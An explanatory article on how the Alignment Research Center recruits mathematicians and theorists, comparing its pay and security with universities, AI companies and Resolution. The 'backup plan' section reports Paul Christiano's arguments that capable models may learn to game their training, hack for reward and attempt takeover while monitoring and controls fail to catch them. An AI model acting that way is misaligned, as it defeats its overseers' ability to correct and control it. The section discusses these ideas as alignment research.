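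Wu had already tried a version of ARC's problem. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studied small networks that combine two rearrangements of a set of objects into one. Five objects have 120 rearrangements, so a network that combines two of them has 14,400 possible inputs. Earlier researchers had given two conflicting explanations of how such networks get the right answer.

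Wu and his co-authors proposed a more complete explanation and tested it with a program. The program takes the network's weights and an explanation, and returns an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. A false explanation can make the guarantee uselessly low but never too high. For five objects, the program ran three times faster than trying every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee.

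ARC scores explanations in a similar way, but asks for an estimate where Wu's program gives a proof. MATS credits the paper by Wu and colleagues to three of its fellows, including Wu, and MATS's *Wilson Wu* adds that he had worked on other approaches to interpretability too. (Gabe Wu, who worked on ARC's rare-event experiments as a visitor, is a different person.)

It is harder to tell whether Neyman and Lecomte were interested in alignment before they came to ARC. Both had accounts on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site about how to do the most good, where AI risk is a common topic. In his biography there, Lecomte says he is interested in AI alignment, but he also mentions his visit to ARC, so the biography doesn't show whether he was interested before the visit.

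Robinson's Oxford page mentions number theory, running and music, but not AI. Winer's CV lists no AI safety work before ARC, although he had co-written a 2024 paper that treats neural networks like the magnets he studied as a physicist. Robinson and Winer are the most likely examples of people ARC attracted from outside AI safety. The evidence is weak, since many academics worry about AI without saying so on their professional pages.

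Three recruits clearly had prior contact with AI safety, two may have had some, and two have no recorded contact. It is unclear whether Matolcsi had any.

### Interns and visitors who came before the advertisement

Neyman writes on the Alignment Research Center (ARC) blog that he first interned there in 2022. He and Lecomte are the only two of the eight who definitely started as interns or visitors, and Winer first tried the work as an outside collaborator. ARC says most of its team first came as visitors, so some of the others probably did too.

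A long time could pass between visiting ARC and taking a job there. Neyman and Lecomte both returned to their doctorates, which they finished in 2024 and 2025, and kept working on ARC's problems in the meantime. Neyman, Christiano and a third researcher wrote the 2022 paper that introduced the heuristic estimator.

Neyman then devoted a chapter of his thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, to the subject, under the name "deductive estimation". He found little earlier work on formalising it. Apart from ARC's own paper, the closest was perhaps a 2012 piece by Terence Tao, which used a presumption of independence to argue informally for the ABC conjecture in number theory. Because this work could count towards his Columbia doctorate, Neyman could pursue it for years before he had to choose between ARC and a university.

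ARC's public offer of precise problems came too late to have brought in either Lecomte or Neyman. ARC published its first formal problems in November 2022 and advertised "concrete problems" to theorists in June 2023. By then Lecomte had already visited, and Neyman had helped to write the problems. ARC may still have described some of the mathematics to them privately.

Of the people who first appear at ARC after June 2023, Robinson and Winer best fit the profile ARC wanted that year. They had strong theoretical training in mathematics and physics and no obvious history in alignment. Wu is closer to the 2021 profile of someone who already had ideas about the problem. Matolcsi started in October 2023, about when someone hired through that summer's round might have started. Across both periods, ARC recruited from all three of the fields it named, though in very small numbers.

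### Four departures

Of the four, only Matolcsi has publicly given a loss of confidence in ARC's plan as the reason for leaving. Matolcsi now works for the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that helps enforce the EU's AI Act.

Robinson left ARC but kept working on its ideas. According to MATS's *George Robinson*, he is now an independent researcher who wants to lead a group in London supporting the same agenda. His MATS fellowship projects cover mechanistic estimation, the theory of heuristic arguments and no-coincidence principles. He lives in London, which may have contributed to his departure, though he hasn't said so. ARC's earlier fellowship listing allowed for a fellow based in London, while the later MATS listing, which doesn't include Robinson, mentions only Berkeley.

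The other two departures are harder to interpret. Xu was still publishing alignment research in September 2024 and was an outside collaborator by January 2026, so the full-time job probably ended between those dates. Neyman disappeared from ARC's listings during 2026, but his website still describes him as a researcher there. Neither has given a public reason.

### The people missing from the list

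The researchers have written little about why they joined. Lecomte says that since 2023 he has been moving towards "slightly more useful things", which suggests that he wanted his work to matter outside complexity theory. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Neyman compared his options to random points on a chart and said he felt lucky that one of them, a job on ARC's theory team, had landed in the top-right corner. Because he attributes the match to luck, his account is weak evidence of how well the pitch would work on other people.

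The list also leaves out everyone who turned ARC down or whom ARC rejected, so it doesn't show how well the pitch worked on complexity theorists. It would contain one clear complexity theorist whether only one applied, thirty applied and ARC rejected 29, or ARC made five offers and four people chose to stay at their universities. The pitch would have failed to interest complexity theorists in the first case, interested many in the second, and persuaded only one of the five to join in the third.

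Visitors who didn't stay are only slightly easier to trace. Vaintrob wrote about his trial in 2024, but most visitors haven't written about theirs. The Alignment Research Center credits Stavrianos, Zihao Chen, Jiawei Li and Michael Sklar with work behind one of its posts, but doesn't say which of them were visitors or whether it offered any of them a job.

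## Competing offers from universities and AI companies

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) could outbid universities for young mathematicians from the start. In December 2021, and again in June 2023, it offered researchers $150,000 to $400,000 a year, depending on experience. Postdoctoral researchers in Berkeley earn far less. Topos Institute's *Postdoctoral Researcher*, an advertisement for a one-year job at a nonprofit that develops new mathematics, lists a top salary of $95,000 for 2026. The post in UC Santa Cruz's *Brooks Lab, Assistant Project Scientist, Biomolecular Engineering* pays somewhat more, but is in cancer genetics.

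AI companies and newer nonprofits now recruit theorists too. OpenAI's job listing *Research Scientist, Mathematical Sciences*, posted in September 2025 and closed by the following July, offered equity on top of a salary. Anthropic sought professors in quantitative fields, technical founders and senior engineers for its Residency, and did not require a background in machine learning. Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies neural networks with a statistical theory called singular learning theory, was hiring theorists in the spring of 2026. Some of its leaders then helped found Resolution, at first called Sequent, which published its pay scale in the job listing *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*.

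| Employer and post | Date | Advertised pay | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Research Center, researchers and interns | December 2021 | $150,000–400,000 a year; interns $15,000 a month | Full-time or internship |
| Alignment Research Center, researchers | June 2023 | $150,000–400,000 a year | Full-time, or a visit of one to three months |
| Topos Institute, postdoctoral researcher | 2026 | $85,000–95,000 a year | 12 months, with a possible extension |
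| UC Santa Cruz, assistant project scientist | August 2026 | $100,400–121,700 a year | One year, renewable |
| OpenAI, research scientist | September 2025 | $380,000–460,000 a year, plus equity | Full-time |
| Anthropic, Residency | Closed 22 November 2026 | Equivalent to $350,000–500,000 a year | Six weeks, three months or six months |
| Timaeus, research scientist | Spring 2026 | $80,000–200,000 a year | Remote, or at one of three hubs |
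| Resolution, research scientist | September 2026 | $236,000–930,000 a year | Full-time in Berkeley |

ARC's current hiring page gives no pay range, so its salaries may have risen since 2023. As a nonprofit, it has no shares to give its staff. In 2023, it had one advantage over most companies in hiring foreign theorists. It could sponsor visas and was exempt from the annual cap on H-1B visas, the usual US work visa for graduates, while most companies have to enter a lottery for them. Universities are also exempt.

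Neither academic post in the table is a professorship. Assistant professors generally earn more than postdocs, especially in computer science, and US universities usually pay them for nine months and let them add summer pay from grants. But universities have less freedom than ARC to raise an offer. The University of California uses a statewide scale to set the minimum pay for each rank, though it can pay more to compete for a candidate. UC Berkeley's *Assistant Project Scientist* (2025), an advertisement for a mathematics post, is an example.

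A professor who joined ARC would also give up freedom and security that salary doesn't measure. With tenure, a mathematician can spend ten years on an unpopular problem, drop it at any time, and take on students to help. ARC's researchers help choose the group's direction but then have to work within it, and it has changed several times since 2021. If the current direction fails by the summer of 2027, as Christiano thinks it may, someone who had resigned a professorship to join might find it hard to get another.

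In other respects ARC resembles a university department. According to *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, its researchers publish papers and give talks, and the office it shares with other groups provides free breakfast, lunch and dinner.

The Anthropic Residency requires a shorter commitment. A professor could fit six weeks into a summer, perhaps working remotely, and would earn about $40,000 even at the lowest advertised rate. Ten weeks at ARC's old intern rate comes to about $35,000, though ARC set that rate for more junior people. But Anthropic wants residents who intend to move into AI research full-time, and most of its full-time research jobs require living in San Francisco.

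Residents also have less freedom than professors to choose their problems. Anthropic wants senior people largely because they are good at setting a research direction and choosing worthwhile problems, yet its researchers outline the residents' problems and match them to each person's interests. Every resident gets a mentor, a computing budget and time for private study. Possible mentors include Evan Hubinger, who guided Mark Xu's research at MIRI before Xu went to ARC.

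For people earlier in their careers, Anthropic runs a fellowship that requires neither a doctorate nor experience in machine learning. More than 35% of past fellows have since joined the company full-time. By comparison, ARC predicted in 2023 that it would invite about half of its visitors to stay.

Proving theorems about AI doesn't always pay well. Dovetail's ten-week fellowship in 2026 on the mathematics of agents offered £30 an hour, or about £12,000 in total for someone working full-time.

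### A larger nonprofit with some of the same interests

Resolution is ARC's most direct competitor. Its founders include Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, and Daniel Murfet, head of research at Timaeus. They planned to have a staff of 40 to 80 within two years, according to their June 2026 launch post, *Sequent scale and automation*. ARC had five full-time researchers that September.

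The founders pointed out that no large AI alignment organisation focused on theory, and named ARC as one of the excellent smaller ones. They also listed heuristic arguments and low-probability estimation, ARC's own subjects, among the areas they hoped to pursue themselves or share with other groups. They noted that this research keeps producing conjectures in complexity theory that people from other parts of the field might be able to settle. A complexity theorist who likes ARC's problems may therefore soon be able to work on them elsewhere.

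In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution described its pay as well above nonprofit and academic norms, though it wouldn't match the equity that leading AI companies give. The grant guarantees $108 million. The other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs, which gives Resolution a financial reason to recruit quickly.

The effect on salaries is already visible. Timaeus's previous hiring round, which closed in January 2026, offered $80,000 to $160,000. By the spring the top figure was $200,000, but that included a 25% bonus for working at one of its hubs. Without the bonus it was still $160,000, so the underlying band may not have changed. Within months, the lowest salary at Resolution's Berkeley office was $236,000. Someone who could lead a large and ambiguous area of research there would probably start at $451,000,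 more than the top of ARC's range in 2023.

Those figures come from an advertisement for philosophers, although a doctorate in mathematics also counts. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Research Engineer* lists the same five Berkeley salaries for engineers, so the scale probably also applies to mathematicians elsewhere in Resolution. Remote engineers earn less, starting at $141,000.

Resolution's founders admitted that experienced researchers were scarce and that they might worsen the shortage by trying to hire the same people as everyone else. They did not plan to hire anyone who still needed substantial mentoring. Most of ARC's recruits have come from doctoral programmes or other early-career posts, so ARC may face little competition for them. It will find it harder to attract someone senior enough to supervise these recruits.

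Size may also matter for the research. Resolution expects AI companies to demand good security before they share unreleased models, and a large organisation can spread the cost over many projects. But ARC has already worked with an unreleased OpenAI model, so a small group isn't necessarily excluded.

### The argument for a backup plan

ARC can't compete on pay or job security, so its case to theorists has to rest on what the work might achieve. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano argues that ARC is the most promising single backup if existing alignment methods break down, and he estimates a 20–30% chance that they will do so before AI is broadly superhuman. He defines a breakdown as the point when developers can no longer use those methods to get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over.

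Christiano thinks the methods could all fail at about the same stage. Some researchers adjust training in the hope that models will behave well in new situations, but very capable models might learn to do whatever training rewards, however developers set it up. Others build monitoring and controls to stop a takeover attempt. He expects these to fail eventually, when people can't tell a real warning from a false alarm and so can't recognise malicious behaviour even if another AI system points it out. Better tests might still reveal that a model is misaligned, but developers could do little in response except more of the same training and monitoring.

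Christiano expects that existing methods would then give people months or years to find something else. He thinks delaying uncontrollable AI by four years would be very hard, even after dramatic evidence of danger. The people in charge would be dealing with immediate threats and have little attention left for new theory. AI systems could help, but people would have to understand and trust their solutions very quickly in an unfamiliar field. He therefore wants somebody to do as much of the thinking as possible beforehand.

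Christiano doubts the objection that researchers will know much more once they have seen how the old methods fail. In 2016 he described how powerful AI might work, and he thinks the description still fits well in 2026. He also sees no interesting conceptual difference between a model that tries to hack into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to get a reward and one that would try to take over the US government. His opinion of his own forecast is modest evidence, but the hacking example is more persuasive because researchers can already study that kind of failure.

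Most of this supports having some backup, not ARC's in particular. Christiano's technical reason for preferring ARC's approach is that it would probably work even if competitive training always produced models that game their training. ARC wants to define a training objective that covers situations nobody can reproduce in a laboratory, so it would rely less on good behaviour happening to carry over to them. He sees the most ambitious interpretability research as a similar bet, but thinks ARC is significantly more likely to succeed.

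Resolution's founders share much of his worry, but they know of no single approach that is highly likely to work, and they plan to pursue several at once. A theorist who accepts the need for a backup could reasonably choose either employer.

Christiano accepts the main argument for working on something other than alignment theory. He believes developers could make an AI takeover significantly less likely by pushing existing methods much harder. Even in the 70–80% of cases where those methods could work, he sees enough danger that "the default thing for a technical person to do is try to reduce it". Complexity theorists used to have an obvious reason not to follow this default, because machine learning teams had little use for them. The Anthropic Residency weakens that reason, since Anthropic will now pay them while they learn what they need.

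Christiano estimates that ARC has about a one-in-ten chance of technical success. If that is independent of whether existing methods fail, there is a 2–3% chance that they fail and ARC has a replacement ready. Those odds could easily justify a team much larger than ARC's, but a theorist can't tell from them whether one more person would do more good at ARC or at Anthropic.

A commenter on the post thought Christiano was too generous to existing methods. The commenter thought no current technique had a real chance of working on much stronger systems, and believed that different companies' models had caused cybersecurity incidents at roughly similar rates even though the companies invested very different amounts in alignment. If the commenter is right, improving those methods is worth less and a backup is worth more. But the commenter gave no figures, and similar rates of one kind of incident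 can't show that alignment work in general achieves nothing. Christiano replied that he thought such work was more likely to help than the commenter did, but didn't pursue the argument.

### Who has moved between these employers

The documented moves are too few to show which employers researchers usually choose. Christiano and Hilton went to ARC after working at OpenAI, and four others came from doctoral programmes or a postdoctoral post. Nobody is known to have left a professorship for ARC.

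At least two professors left their universities to work on alignment, but neither joined ARC. Resolution says that Murfet gave up tenure in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus. De Bona, who strengthened ARC's no-coincidence conjecture, left an assistant professorship for independent research. Scott Aaronson kept his professorship at the University of Texas, working at OpenAI while on leave, and has also helped ARC as an outside collaborator. In 2026 Timaeus announced a fellowship for tenured faculty and senior researchers who want to contribute while keeping their academic posts.

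No researcher who left ARC's theory team is documented as having joined a university or an AI company. It isn't clear whether ARC offered Vaintrob a job after his trial, and nobody appears to have written publicly about turning down a job offer from ARC.

Murfet went to an organisation that pays modestly by the standards of AI, and De Bona did not join any employer. These cases are weak evidence that theorists don't move for money, because people seldom publish essays about leaving for a higher salary. A professor who read ARC's posts and stayed put would also leave no record. It is safer to infer that ARC has mostly attracted people who did not yet have a permanent academic post.

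### Hiring mathematicians when AI proves theorems

All of these employers want mathematicians at a time when AI systems can do much of what mathematicians trained to do. Resolution's founders gave the example of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which frontier models helped disprove. It states that among n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. One of ARC's own conjectures was disproved in a similar way, after about a person-year of work.

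Resolution, Timaeus and Anthropic still see a use for mathematical training. Resolution argues that research also requires judgement about which theorems to prove, and that the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions. It values theory partly as a way to filter ideas. If a proposed line of research has to pass both a mathematical argument and an experiment, AI systems can try many more ideas without people having to examine each one closely.

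The main bottleneck at Timaeus is now checking and directing the work of AI assistants, which Timaeus compares to supervising graduate students. A researcher has to judge quickly whether someone else's work is correct, find the parts most likely to be wrong, and set tasks whose results can be checked.

Professors have years more practice at this kind of judgement than most new graduates, which helps explain why Anthropic will pay a professor who knows nothing about machine learning up to the equivalent of $500,000 a year. ARC needs similar judgement but has mainly recruited people early in their careers.

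The evidence for this change comes mostly from job advertisements, and employers have reason to flatter the people they want to hire. Anthropic notes that many senior AI researchers started out as physicists, mathematicians, neuroscientists or software engineers, but this counts only those who switched successfully. Mathematical judgement also may not carry over completely. Mathematicians judge definitions partly by what they can prove with them, and a definition of honesty could lead to elegant theorems while failing to describe what a real model does. Resolution's founders expect their theories to be simplifications, so they would want experiments to back up even a formal proof.

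Some employers also want mathematicians to help AI systems take over more of the work. *Research Scientist, Mathematical Sciences* (2025) describes a job designing data and shaping the training and evaluation of OpenAI's models. The job is for people who hold or recently held an academic post in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science.

Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* extends the idea to questions that have no single checkable answer. It offers philosophers, economists, lawyers and others $100,000 to $167,000 for four months to turn their expertise into tests and training environments for Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Resolution plans to gather data on how its own experts exercise judgement, so that models can improve at that too. If these efforts succeed, the skills that companies now pay professors so much for may become cheap within a few years.

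Christiano expects AI to make ARC's researchers redundant eventually. A tenured professor would probably keep a salary even then, while a resident's contract ends after six months at most. A theorist who mainly wants security therefore has good reason to stay at a university. Someone who accepts Christiano's argument, though, has a reason to leave soon, because human theorists may be able to contribute to alignment for only a few more years.
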